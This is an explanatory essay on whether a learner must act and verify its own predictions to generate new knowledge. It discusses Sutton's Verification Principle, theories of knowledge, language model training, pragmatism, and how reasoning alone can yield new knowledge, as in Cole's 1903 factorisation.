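# Must an agent act and test its own predictions to generate new knowledge?

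## The argument and the terms it depends on

Philosophers who work in epistemology, the study of knowledge, have long asked where knowledge comes from. Possible sources include reasoning, observation, other people's word, and trying things to see what happens. The question gained practical importance when companies began to build language models, AI systems that learn from very large collections of text. Some researchers hold that these systems can rearrange what people already know but never add to it, because they don't act in the world and so can't find out whether their new ideas are true. Others think this view is mistaken about knowledge, the systems, or both.

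The argument is a composite, since different writers have defended different parts of it. It runs as follows.

1. A claim counts as knowledge only if someone can verify it.
2. Verifying a claim means testing a prediction that follows from it.
3. Testing a prediction requires action.
4. The action must be the knower's own.

The conclusion is that a purely passive learner, one that neither chose its data nor influenced how the data came about, generates no new verified knowledge. Here, verifying a claim means checking it by a procedure that could have shown it to be false. A test compares a prediction with an outcome that nobody used to make the prediction.

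Steps 1 and 4 are close to Richard Sutton's Verification Principle, which holds that an AI can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it is able to check that knowledge for itself. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error), stated the principle in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a reason for step 4 in an essay on Read the Sequences. Someone who has watched a beaver chew a log will recognise the next beaver, whatever it is called, but someone who has only heard facts about "beavers" may fail to recognise one.

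Taken strictly, the four steps prove too much, because they imply that a student who learned the date of a battle from a book does not know it. The argument is therefore restricted to new knowledge. Perhaps the student can rely on whoever first checked the date, which isn't possible for a claim nobody has checked. The restriction is sensible, but it weakens step 4. If students can rely on other people's checks of old claims, a defender must explain why a learner could not propose a new claim and rely on someone else's experiment to check it.

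The word "verified" in the conclusion also matters, because having an idea, having good reason to believe it and having checked it are different things. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a new diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. A passive learner might well come up with the diet, and might even have decent grounds for recommending it, but according to the argument it couldn't check whether the diet works.

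### What counts as knowledge

In the traditional account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a person knows a claim *p* exactly when *p* is true, the person believes *p*, and the person is justified in believing it. Philosophers call this "justified true belief". The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who flips a coin and feels sure, for no particular reason, that it will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

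In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that these conditions are not enough. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had described a similar case in the eighth century. A traveller looking for water sees a mirage and concludes that there is water ahead. By luck there is water at that spot, under a rock. The belief is true and the traveller has a reason for it, but the reason has nothing to do with the water, and few philosophers would call it knowledge. Philosophers have since proposed many ways to fix the conditions, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports no consensus that any of them succeeds.

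Reliabilists look instead at the process that produced the belief. On the simplest version of their theory, a person knows *p* if *p* is true, the person believes it, and the belief came from a reliable process, meaning one whose results are mostly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) recounts David Armstrong's comparison of a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. A thermometer does this without checking itself. If reliabilism is correct, a passive learner whose training happened to make it reliable could know things it had never tested, which is a problem for the four-step argument. Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against having such a power, and who one day finds himself believing that the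 President is in New York. BonJour judged this belief unjustified. People who agree will probably be somewhat inclined to think that a knower should be able to check its beliefs.

All of these accounts require a believer, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model is one. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object to treating language models as agents when they are models. If a language model has no beliefs, the conclusion about text follows without the four steps. The argument therefore matters most to people who accept that a machine could in principle know something, or who care about what people come to know by using one.

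Step 2 ties verification to prediction, and some reinforcement learning researchers try to express everything an agent knows as predictions of what it will sense if it behaves in a given way. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) argued that accuracy alone does not make such a prediction knowledge. They took recordings of a person operating a robotic arm and had two learners predict the angle of the elbow motor over roughly the next two and a half seconds. The learners used the same method and differed only in how they represented the arm's state. One learner's output rose before the angle rose and fell before it fell. The other's only followed the current angle, so it was not really predicting, yet it had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. Verification in step 2 therefore has to check whether the output changes before the outcome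 does, as well as how large the error is.

### New to the learner and new to the world

A belief is new to the learner if the learner did not hold it before, and new to the world if nobody had held or recorded it before. Children constantly acquire beliefs that are new to them, and nobody in the dispute denies that a passive learner can do so too. The argument is about beliefs that are new to the world.

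One kind of novelty takes very little effort to produce. The blogger Andy Masley asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to estimate how many pieces of avocado toast from Washington, DC restaurants would cost as much as renovating the city's Union Station. The answer was about half a billion. Masley could see good reasons to believe each premise, the figure appears to be true, and very likely nobody had believed it before, so by the traditional definition it is new knowledge. Masley adds that two web searches, one for each price, would have produced the same result.

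The example refutes the claim that AI cannot create new knowledge, but it is weaker evidence against the four-step argument. A defender of step 4 can answer that a human did the knowing and the checking, since Masley came to hold the belief and looked over the sources. The figure also comes from dividing one price by another, and other people had already established both prices, so only the result of the division was in doubt.

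The serious dispute is about claims that the existing record does not settle in this way, such as whether an untried drug works. Masley suspects that critics really have new concepts in mind, and he concedes that it is hard to imagine today's kind of model inventing negative numbers if its training text had contained no hint of them. (A reader replied that people did not invent negative numbers from nothing either, but pieced them together over a long time.) *Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) rejects the view that AI can generate genuine novelty and new knowledge. Understanding AI's *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (2026) argues more narrowly that systems built on current language models cannot learn from experiments as richly as human scientists do, because they have no reliable way to build up implicit knowledge from data they encounter after training. Neither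 objection is plainly about cases like avocado toast, and the second would stand even if the system ran the experiments itself. Acting may be necessary for discovery without being sufficient, and the four-step argument is only about whether it is necessary.

### Computing, looking and intervening

Most of the disagreement over step 3 comes from the word "action", which can mean at least three things.

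It can mean computing, in the sense of carrying out a procedure without knowing its result in advance. Deep Blue, the chess program IBM built in the 1990s, scored each of its moves by searching through possible continuations, without moving a piece on a board. Sutton counts this search as verification of the program's belief that a move is good. Step 3 is easy to accept with this meaning, since comparing a prediction with an outcome is itself a computation. But the step then excludes almost nothing, because a model learning from text also computes constantly.

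Acting can also mean looking, such as pointing a telescope, opening a file or choosing which record to read. Looking is observation, which means recording what happens without setting any of the variables of interest. A learner that chooses where to look is not purely passive, because it partly controls which data it gets, but it doesn't change what it looks at.

In its strongest sense, action means intervening, which is setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Theorists of causation write this as do(*X* = *x*). For example, someone intervenes by turning a thermostat to 25 degrees regardless of the weather or what the household would otherwise have chosen, whereas reading the thermostat is only observation.

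A single check can involve more than one of these. In a note written the day before his essay on verification, Sutton (2001) uses the example of the claim that a book is on a table. The claim is very easy to state, but even a partial description of the check is complicated, since it includes what one sees and feels on picking the book up. A sceptic about step 3 will answer that a glance would have been enough, which seems right for a claim about where a book is.

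Claims about cause and effect are harder to check at a glance, and people defend step 3 in its strongest sense for these claims. In a passage that New Savanna's *Intelligence requires agency* (2023) excerpts, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues that however regularly *Y* follows *X*, the only way to know that *X* causes *Y* is to prevent *X* and see whether *Y* still happens. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more cautious argument against the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for an AI that explains the world from observations and takes no actions in it. The post argues that nobody can deduce the correct causal model (a description of which variables determine which others, and how) "without causal assumptions or taking actions". This allows assumptions to take the place of actions, and a commenter responded that some causal assumptions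 are easy to come by, for instance that causes generally precede their effects, or that people are usually right when they use causal language. The reply was that a system relying on such assumptions would be indexing human knowledge and not doing science, and that the order of cause and effect does not settle much.

So step 3 is nearly trivial if "action" means computing, and contested if it means intervening. The four steps support the conclusion only if "action" has the same meaning throughout. If someone defends step 3 by pointing out that every check is something one *does*, and then concludes that a system without a body or a laboratory can discover nothing, they have switched from the first meaning to the second.

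### How language models learn

A text-trained model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained by trial and error. Its training repeats one operation an enormous number of times. The program takes a stretch of text and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It then compares these probabilities with what does come next. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next word or fragment. With natural logarithms, the error is about 2.3 if *p* was 0.1, and about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

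This learning is fully passive, because the model does not choose the text and its predictions do not affect which word comes next. Whether it involves testing is less clear, and Dwarkesh Patel and Richard Sutton disagree about this in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). Patel suggests that the model predicts what comes next and then updates on the surprise. Sutton answers that the next word is what the model should *say*, and that a model of the world would have to predict how the world will respond. Both have a point. Each training step compares a prediction with an outcome that was not used to make it, which meets the definition of a test. But the prediction is about a text, so if the text states that a drug cured a patient, the model has tested its expectation about the sentence without any contact with the patient.

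Most models that people now use are no longer purely text-trained. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) describes the standard further training of models that reason step by step. The developers' software samples many attempts at a problem, scores them, typically for correctness, and reinforces the best. Many models also use tools to search the web, or to write a program, run it and read the error message. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) wrote that language models lacked a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects, but gave reasons to expect that the loop would soon close. It has now closed for models that run their own code, at least within the computer. Running a program is a small intervention, since the model sets something and then sees what follows.

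Sutton accepts the consequence and limits his criticism to some systems. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that "ordinary" generative AI, which does not evaluate its own output while running, cannot tell which of its new ideas are good. He exempts systems that add search, formal checking or trial-and-error learning, and names the programming tool Claude Code among those capable of true discovery. The conclusion of the four-step argument therefore applies to a smaller class of systems than the public quarrel about "AI" suggests.

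### Where the rival views part from the argument

Those who think reasoning is enough reject step 2. They say a mathematician who proves a theorem has verified it without waiting for any outcome in the world, and that a proof is an action only in the sense of computing, if it is one at all. Those who think observation and reports are enough reject step 3 in its strong sense, because a learner can compare a prediction with events it only watches or reads about. The remaining rivals can accept that somebody has to intervene, but they reject step 4 because they think one party can act while another learns. A separate objection to step 1 is that a prediction can be knowledge even if nobody can test it.

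## The case that a knower must act and check the results

The idea that knowing depends on doing is older than computers. In the 1870s the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce tied the meaning of an idea to its practical effects, and fifty years later John Dewey criticized the view that a knower only observes. Sutton's argument about AI resembles theirs, although he starts from a practical worry about who will keep a very large store of knowledge correct.

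### Peirce and Dewey

Peirce's *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) states the rule that philosophers now call the pragmatic maxim. Under this rule, we find out what an idea means by listing the effects we take its object to have that could conceivably matter in practice, and those effects are its whole meaning. Calling something hard, for example, means that many other substances will not scratch it. The rule rests on the view that a belief is a habit of acting in certain ways when the occasion arises, so two people who would act alike in every possible circumstance hold the same belief, even if they word it differently.

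The maxim is about meaning, and someone could accept it without thinking that a knower must act. It does support step 2 of the argument, because if a claim amounts to its expected effects, checking the claim means finding out whether those effects occur. But observation may be enough to find that out. Peirce gives the composition of the stars as one example of a question that had recently seemed hopeless, and astronomers answered it by analysing starlight, without doing anything to a star.

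According to the Gifford Archives' page on *The Quest for Certainty*, Dewey's lectures at the University of Edinburgh in 1928 and 1929 began with an old division between theory and practice, which he thought had held back human progress. He blamed the division for what he called the spectator theory of knowledge, in which the thing known is complete before anyone inquires into it, and knowing it changes nothing. In *The Naturalization of Intelligence*, one of the lectures, Dewey answered that the knower is a participant, and that the things we know are the consequences of actions we have directed at a problem.

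Dewey illustrates this with the example of a doctor in the lecture *The Seat of Intellectual Authority*. When the doctor is first called, the sick person is a problem to investigate, not yet something known. The doctor taps the patient's chest, takes the pulse and temperature, and draws on medicine for ideas about what the illness might be. Those ideas suggest what else to examine. Dewey wished philosophers had called the results "takens" instead of "data" ("givens"), because the doctor selects them for a purpose. For Dewey, anything else the senses provide is only raw material until someone acts deliberately and notes the result.

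Dewey also appealed to the quantum physics of his day. To see an electron, at least one particle of light has to strike it, which displaces it, so the observer's apparatus affects the result. This argument seems weaker than the doctor example. Dewey granted that the effect is insignificant for large bodies, and light displaces an electron whether or not anyone planned to look. At most, the argument shows that observing involves a physical interaction, which a defender of passive learning can accept.

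Dewey also used "action" broadly. He admitted that astronomers cannot alter a distant star, but thought that deliberately changing the conditions under which they view it was equivalent in principle. He even counted work with symbols as an operation that yields mathematical knowledge. So his account doesn't by itself support step 3 in its strongest sense, where acting means intervening. But he does give a good reason to value control over an inquiry. The doctor can choose each examination in light of the last one, while a learner with a fixed set of records depends on someone having recorded the right thing.

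### Sutton's two essays of November 2001

When Sutton wrote about verification in 2001, some of the best-known AI projects, most famously Doug Lenat's CYC, were building large databases of facts by hand. Such a database might contain the statement "Birds have wings", but Sutton complained that it had no way to verify the statement. People had to find the errors and any problems caused by interactions between entries. Sutton, whose slogan was "Never program anything bigger than your head", concluded that such systems would always be brittle and could never grow beyond what people can monitor and understand.

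Many early chess programs contained advice about which kinds of move to make in which kinds of position. There were a great many kinds of position, and the rules interfered with one another more as programmers added advice. Programs that searched through possible continuations soon beat these programs. In Sutton's view, a searching program does better because it can check whether a move leads to a good position, so nobody has to maintain a list of good moves.

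Deep Blue could do this only for its choice of move. It couldn't search to the end of the game, so it scored the positions where its search stopped, using a function that people had tuned and that it never assessed. If the function overrated some kind of position, the search would steer towards it. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, improved its own scoring function by playing against itself. It moved its score for each position towards its score for the next one, and at the end of a game towards the actual result.

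Neither program had to learn what its moves would do, because the rules of the game specify that. Outside games, people often don't know what their actions will lead to. Sutton gives the examples of whether Leslie will be in her office if he takes a bagel there, and how long it will take to drive to work. A planner with wrong answers can search perfectly and still fail. Sutton complained that AI systems almost never checked their answers, because their designers typed them in and assumed they were right.

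The Verification Principle is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a computer with the correct rules can search a game tree without any contact with the world. If that search counts as verification, a computer-checked proof seems to count too. His case for acting in the world rests on the examples of Leslie's office and the drive to work, where nobody can write down the rules in advance.

The day before, Sutton (2001) had distinguished grounding from verification in robots. A robot's knowledge is grounded if it connects to what the robot senses and does. A robot that recognises doorways with a camera, and steers by them, has a grounded idea of a doorway. But suppose it mistakes something else for a doorway, tries to go through and cannot. If this failure does not change how it recognises doorways, the robot has grounding without verification, and a person will have to correct it. Sutton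 thought most robots of the time were like this.

In his chair example, a detector that lights up when the camera sees a chair still depends on people to say which things are chairs. If the robot also has a routine for trying to sit down, and can measure whether it succeeded, it can improve its detector of "sittable things" on its own. The measure of success is fairly easy to add, but the routine is hard, as with the book on the table. To check that the lunchroom is one floor down, a robot must be able to find the stairs, open doors, deal with a closed stairway and recognise the lunchroom when it arrives.

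The chair example also has a drawback, which Sutton seems willing to accept. A robot that corrects its concept of a chair by sitting will end up with a different concept from ours, because it can sit on a low wall but not on an antique chair behind a rope. Sutton says his AI would maintain representations "perhaps different from those of others". That is fine for a robot that needs somewhere to sit, but it is more of a problem if the aim is to produce new knowledge that other people can use.

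Sutton's main reason for saying that the AI must do the checking *itself* is that a system can only get so large if people have to maintain every entry. This is a strong argument about how to build large systems, but it doesn't show that a single claim isn't knowledge just because somebody else checked it.

### Turning knowledge into predictions

A system that checks itself needs its knowledge in a form it can compare with experience. In his interview with Patel, Sutton described an agent's life as a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. In his view, the agent's knowledge consists of statements about that stream, such as what will happen if it does a certain thing, so the agent can test them by waiting to see how the stream continues.

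The main tool for this is the general value function. In reinforcement learning, an ordinary value function gives the total reward that an agent can expect from its present situation onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The general version replaces reward with any signal the agent can measure. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the examples of whether a loud bang has just occurred and whether a tree is visible. Written out, the function is

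*v*(*s*) = E[ *C*₁ + γ₁*C*₂ + γ₁γ₂*C*₃ + γ₁γ₂γ₃*C*₄ + … ]

where

- *s* is the state, meaning the agent's present situation;
- *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are the values of the chosen signal, called the cumulant, one step from now, two steps from now and so on;
- γ₁, γ₂ and so on are discounts, numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the state at each step and set how much everything after that step counts;
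- E is the expected value, or average over the ways things might go, if the agent starts in *s* and chooses its actions by a fixed rule π, called the policy.

Suppose a robot must predict how many steps it will take to touch a wall if it drives straight ahead. Driving straight ahead is the policy. The signal is 1 at every step, and the discount is 1 until the robot touches the wall, when the discount is 0. If the robot touches the wall on the fourth step, then γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are 1 and γ₄ is 0. Every signal after the fourth is multiplied by 0, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, the number of steps.

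Now suppose the robot had predicted 6. It corrects itself by moving part of the way towards what it observed:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (observed − old estimate) = 6 + 0.1 × (4 − 6) = 5.8

The number α, here 0.1, is the step size. A step size of 1 would move the robot's estimate straight to 4, but then a single odd drive, such as one where a wheel slipped, would erase everything it had learned. With 0.1, each drive shrinks the gap between the estimate and the observed value by a tenth. If the robot kept observing 4, its estimate would be about 4.2 after twenty drives.

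Many systems update their estimates before the final outcome is known. After one step, the robot can add that step to its estimate from the new position and compare the total with its old estimate. If the estimate from the new position is 4.5, the total is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, and the old estimate moves from 6 to 5.95. This is temporal-difference learning, the "TD" in TD-Gammon. It allows the robot to learn at every step, but the robot is partly checking one prediction against another. Only the step it has taken is observed, and the rest is only as accurate as the robot's later estimates, which depend on what happened when it reached the wall on other drives.

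The method works on physical machines. In *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (2011), a robot learned to predict how much motor power it would use before its light sensor reached its maximum or about two seconds passed, whichever came first. The paper also mentions Sutton's 2009 proposal that a large and varied enough set of predictions could represent *all* knowledge of the world. Sutton's chair fits this scheme quite well, since the policy is trying to sit and the signal is 1 if the attempt succeeds. *Affordance as general value function* (2020) describes a variant that gives the expected sum of the signal if the agent first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. An agent could use this to compare sitting in one place with sitting in another before trying either.

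Other kinds of knowledge are harder to translate into predictions. Sutton gives "Springfield is the capital of Illinois" as an example of what people put into databases. A robot could predict that it will read "Springfield" if it opens an atlas at the right page, and it could test that. But this tests what the atlas contains, and Sutton makes a similar complaint about models trained to predict text. Even for a robot arm, a prediction can have a small error without amounting to knowledge, as Kearney and Pilarski found with their elbow motor.

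The formula also doesn't specify who acts. The policy describes how someone would have to behave for the prediction to apply, but that person need not be the learner. Both of Kearney and Pilarski's learners worked from recordings of somebody else's actions. Researchers have also developed methods for learning about one policy from data that a different policy produced, although these only work if the data include the relevant actions. And when Sutton described knowledge to Patel, he included knowing which events follow others, which a learner could acquire by watching. So the research programme gives step 2 a precise meaning, but it gives step 4 much less support than one might expect from the people who run it.

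Patel suggested that a language model could supply good first guesses, which experience could then correct. Sutton replied that a guess must be about something, and that these models have no ground truth, because nothing in their set-up defines the right thing to say. That may be true of a model that has only learned to predict text, but an agent with a goal could still find the guesses useful, since it can check a guess that came from text in the same way as one of its own.

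### The big world and the human bottleneck

By 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed had founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They explained why in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. By then both were more accepting of prior knowledge. Javed said that developers could train a system as much as they liked beforehand, as long as it kept learning afterwards.

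Their central idea is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent. Sutton thinks this is obvious, because the world contains many other agents. Javed added that even the two largest AI systems on earth could not fully model each other, since each would be as complex as the other. Any agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and an approximation that suits one part of the world will fail in another, so the agent has to keep learning wherever it is. To answer the objection that a large enough agent might eventually catch up, *The World Is Bigger!* treats the agent as part of its environment, which constrains it regardless of its capacity.

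This seems a good argument for learning continually, but continual learning need not involve action. A weather model that receives new measurements every hour can keep correcting itself without choosing any of them. Getting from the big world to step 4 requires the further premise that nobody else will supply the data this particular learner needs. Sometimes that is plainly true. Javed pointed out that if he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out, so only he can find out how to say it. But facts about the stars or a new drug do not depend on who is learning them.

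The interviewers raised synthetic data, meaning training data generated by a program rather than recorded from the world. AI companies use it because the supply of human text is finite. Sutton called it "a big mistake". He argued that the data will be wrong because the program that generates it is small compared with the world. He said no program could generate data about what his interviewers were thinking at that moment, which mattered to him, or about how a particular robot's motors would wear.

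Javed objected instead that someone has to decide which data are good, because anyone can write a program that produces endless data, including data that would make a model worse. At present people make that decision, so the supply of experts limits what the system can learn. His example was a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. Experts would have to work out what suitable training data should look like before anyone could generate it, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not need those experts.

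Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, asked whether developers could use the model's measured error to decide which dataset was better. Javed asked in reply who would generate the data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. That doesn't quite answer her question. If a program can score the results, as it already does when developers train reasoning models, people may still have to write the program, but they don't have to judge every item. The need for people is a much more serious bottleneck where only a person can judge the result than where a computer can run the code or check the proof.

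Huang also mentioned self-driving cars, which some companies had, as she understood it, successfully trained mostly in simulation. Javed answered that a large team of engineers must have built the simulator, found where it differed from the road and fixed it, probably several times. People, rather than the cars, had checked the cars' knowledge against the world. He did not object to simulators themselves, but wanted agents to build their own so that they could correct them when a prediction failed. This position is more moderate than "synthetic data is a mistake" suggests, and it fits the general argument better. A simulator is a set of predictions about the world, and the main question is whether anything corrects them. Javed differs from his critics in thinking that people will not be able to make those corrections at the scale required.

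### Meaning and the body

Sutton doesn't think an agent needs a body. He told Sequoia Capital that an agent could operate entirely on the internet, for instance by directing network traffic and getting better at it. Some cognitive scientists think this leaves out the most important part, the body.

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) compare generative AI with the brain, which many theorists also describe as a model that generates predictions. They argue that an organism's model has a different purpose. An animal has to stay alive, so it needs a model that can predict how its actions will change its sensations and control those changes. Animals also constantly test their models by intervening in their surroundings. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that this contact with the world is essential for genuine understanding, and that the passive models in generative AI lack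 it.

Their view belongs to a theory called active inference, which holds that an organism works to stay in the states that are normal for it. *Active inference goes to school* uses the example of human body temperature, which should be around 37°C. When a prediction and a sensation disagree, the organism can revise the prediction or act to change the sensation. A person who is getting cold usually puts on a coat rather than accepting 35°C as the new normal. On this account, "cold" means something to the person because it is linked to what will happen to them and what they can do about it, whereas a model that has only read about cold has learned which words are used with "cold".

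This is a claim about understanding, and one can accept it and still doubt that it has much bearing on verification. Putting on the coat makes the prediction of 37°C come true, so it is a poor test of that prediction. It does test the person's belief about coats, but anyone can test that belief by measuring the temperature of people with and without coats, without feeling cold themselves. The argument is more convincing for words like "cold" or "tired" than for a claim about the mass of an electron, which the body does not have to keep within safe limits.

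### Knowledge that nobody uses

If knowledge is tied to action, the idea of knowledge that never leads to action should be flawed. Alex Flint (2021) tested this in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*. He was looking for a physical definition of knowledge, and considered defining it as whatever brings about effective action towards a goal.

To make this precise, Flint imagined a go-kart whose computer watches the track and plans its turns. Just as the kart enters a right turn, someone freezes the world and swaps in a left turn. The kart will take the left turn worse than if it had approached a left turn from the start, because it has already prepared to turn right. A simpler kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then adjusts will do equally well either way. Flint suggested that this loss of performance measures how much knowledge a system has built up about its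 surroundings. An advantage of this measure is that the simple kart would still score zero if it recorded all its sensor data on a hard drive, since the recordings wouldn't affect how it drives.

Flint then gave a counterexample. A ship sails along a coast while its crew draws an accurate map, and sinks before anyone else sees it. Nobody ever acts on the map, so by this measure no knowledge built up on board. Yet a visitor would have seen an accurate map taking shape, and Flint thought it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge.

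A pragmatist can reply that knowledge depends on what someone would do with the map, whether or not anyone does it. Peirce said that a habit depends on how it might lead us to act in any possible circumstances, "no matter how improbable they may be". He conceded that it makes very little difference whether we call a stone in the dark at the bottom of the ocean brilliant, but added that someone might fish it up tomorrow. Someone might fish up the map too, and would then steer by it. In a comment on Flint's post, John Wentworth suggested a way to formalize this. A person who can't tell two situations apart has to do the same thing in both. Knowledge removes that constraint, which gives the person more options even if they never use them.

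The reply works, I think most readers would agree, only at a price.

If the link between knowledge and action is only hypothetical, a passive learner could satisfy it too, because its beliefs would also guide action if somebody acted on them. But the sunken map does not undermine the claim that *getting* knowledge requires action, since the crew had to sail along the coast and take measurements to draw it. A diver who recovered the map could learn the shape of the coast without having sailed there, which is a problem only for those who insist that the knower and the sailor be the same person.

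## The case that reasoning alone can produce knowledge

The diver who recovers the map still relies on a crew that measured the coast, but mathematicians don't seem to rely on anyone's measurements. They work out what follows from their assumptions and sometimes reach a claim that nobody has believed before, with more certainty than experiments usually give. If that claim is knowledge, something is wrong with step 2, because nobody tested a prediction about the world to get it. But an old puzzle about logic suggests that mathematicians never learn anything new.

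### The scandal of deduction

A deduction is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. People often explain this by saying that the premises already contain the conclusion. But then anyone who accepts the premises seems to have the conclusion already, and it is hard to see how deriving it could inform them. The philosopher C. D. Broad called the unsolved problem of induction (how we can justify generalising from past cases) a scandal of philosophy. In the 1970s the logician Jaakko Hintikka added that there was also a scandal of deduction, because nobody had explained how deduction gives us new information.

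The standard measure of information makes the puzzle exact by assigning −log₂ *P* bits to a claim with probability *P*. If someone rolls a fair die, "it landed on 2" has a probability of 1/6 and carries about 2.6 bits, while "it landed on an even number" carries 1 bit. Anyone who knows that the die landed on 2 already gives the second claim a probability of 1, so hearing it adds −log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The conclusion of any valid deduction, however long, likewise adds 0 bits for someone who is certain of the premises. By this measure, someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic learns nothing from the proof of a famous theorem.

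The calculation is correct for a reasoner that instantly sees every consequence of its beliefs, but no such reasoner exists. The clues of a well-made Sudoku allow only one solution, so they imply every digit in the grid. Someone who has just read the clues may still have no idea what goes in the middle square. If they then work out that it is a 7, they have removed real uncertainty without receiving any more clues, and can sensibly make a bet that would have been foolish before.

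In his own, narrower answer, Hintikka distinguished depth information, which deduction never increases, from surface information, which increases when a proof has to bring in objects that the premises did not mention. Geometers do this when they draw an extra line through a triangle. No program can compute depth information in general, so it would be unreasonable to assume that a real thinker has it. Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi later objected that, on this account, any deduction that needs only "and", "or" and "not" is still uninformative. Solving a Sudoku is a deduction of that sort, and large ones are hard even for computers. The objection seems right, and it suggests that deduction informs us because it takes a lot of computation, whether or not the proof introduces new objects.

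Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, notes that online encryption relies on this difficulty. In some widely used systems the product is public, and it implies its two factors as surely as the Sudoku clues imply the middle square. An eavesdropper therefore has all the information needed to read the messages, but can't read them without a fast way to find the factors.

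### Cole's factorisation

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 among the numbers he believed to be prime. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it was not prime, but his method did not reveal any factors. So for 27 years mathematicians knew that the factors existed without knowing what they were. Then, at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in October 1903, Frank Nelson Cole presented this:

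2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

According to the mathematician Eric Temple Bell, Cole worked out both sides on the blackboard without speaking, sat down, and received a standing ovation. Bell also reported that finding the factors had taken Cole "three years of Sundays". Bell liked a good story, so the details may not be exact. The arithmetic is easy to confirm, though, because multiplying the nine-digit first factor by the twelve-digit second by hand takes 108 single-digit products and some addition.

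Finding the factors was much harder. Every prime factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 is one more than a multiple of 134, which rules out most candidates. But the smaller factor is 134 × 1,445,580 + 1, so trying only numbers of this form, in order, would have taken nearly 1.5 million divisions. Cole used further results in number theory to shorten the search. Wei's diet of bison and broccoli is the opposite case, because someone can think of it in a second but would need years to check it.

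Before Cole's talk, the audience presumably already believed the rules of arithmetic, which are the only premises the factorisation depends on. Afterwards they knew something new to the world, although nobody had measured anything. They had checked the result themselves, so they did not need to trust Cole or know how he had found the numbers.

### Learning by thinking

Most thinking is less rigorous than arithmetic. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo reviewed the evidence on how such thinking can lead to learning with no new input from outside, as when a driver imagines turning the wheel and sees how to get around an obstacle. In another of Lombrozo's examples, a person knows that today is Wednesday and that they shouldn't use a certain car park on Wednesdays, but still drives into it because they haven't put the two facts together.

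One experiment in the review used thought experiments about moving objects. Many people think that a thrown ball carries an internal force that gradually runs out, a view physicists call the impetus theory. The researcher gave participants some scenarios that tend to bring out this mistake and others that tend to bring out the correct, Newtonian intuition. Many participants found that their own answers conflicted. In a later test they were less likely to give answers based on impetus, although nobody had shown them a moving object. However, the participants had some help, because the researcher already knew the answer and had chosen scenarios likely to produce a conflict.

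In a second experiment, participants judged arguments about reasoning problems without knowing that some were their own from earlier in the study. They rejected about two-thirds of their own invalid arguments and a smaller share of their own valid ones. So people can catch their mistakes by thinking again, but they miss many.

Lombrozo explains such cases much as one would explain the Sudoku. The mind has limited time and memory, so it can't work out every consequence of a new fact immediately and has to leave some until they become useful. Thinking also puts what we know into a form we can use. Converting XLVII to 47 adds no information, but it makes the number much easier to multiply.

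It is clear why deduction gives true conclusions from true premises. It is less clear why imagining and explaining should lead to the truth. Lombrozo suggests that we should expect them to be somewhat reliable to the extent that evolution, experience or design has shaped them to follow how the world works. This partly supports the view that new knowledge requires action. If people can predict how a ball will fly by imagining it, that is probably because they or their ancestors have dealt with many flying objects.

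### Galileo's falling bodies

Aristotle's followers held that heavier bodies fall faster. In a dialogue Galileo published in 1638, one speaker examines this view with a thought experiment. He supposes that a large stone falls with a speed of eight and a small one with a speed of four, then imagines tying them together. The small stone should slow the large one, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so it should fall at more than eight. The speaker concludes that the Aristotelian view contradicts itself, and that stones of different weights fall at the same speed.

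The philosopher James Robert Brown thinks that a few thought experiments, including this one, do something that ordinary reasoning can't. In his view, Galileo's thought experiment refutes an old theory and replaces it with a better one, without new data and without simply deducing the new theory from old beliefs. Brown thinks we grasp a law of nature with the mind, much as Platonists say mathematicians perceive abstract objects, though he accepts that we can get it wrong.

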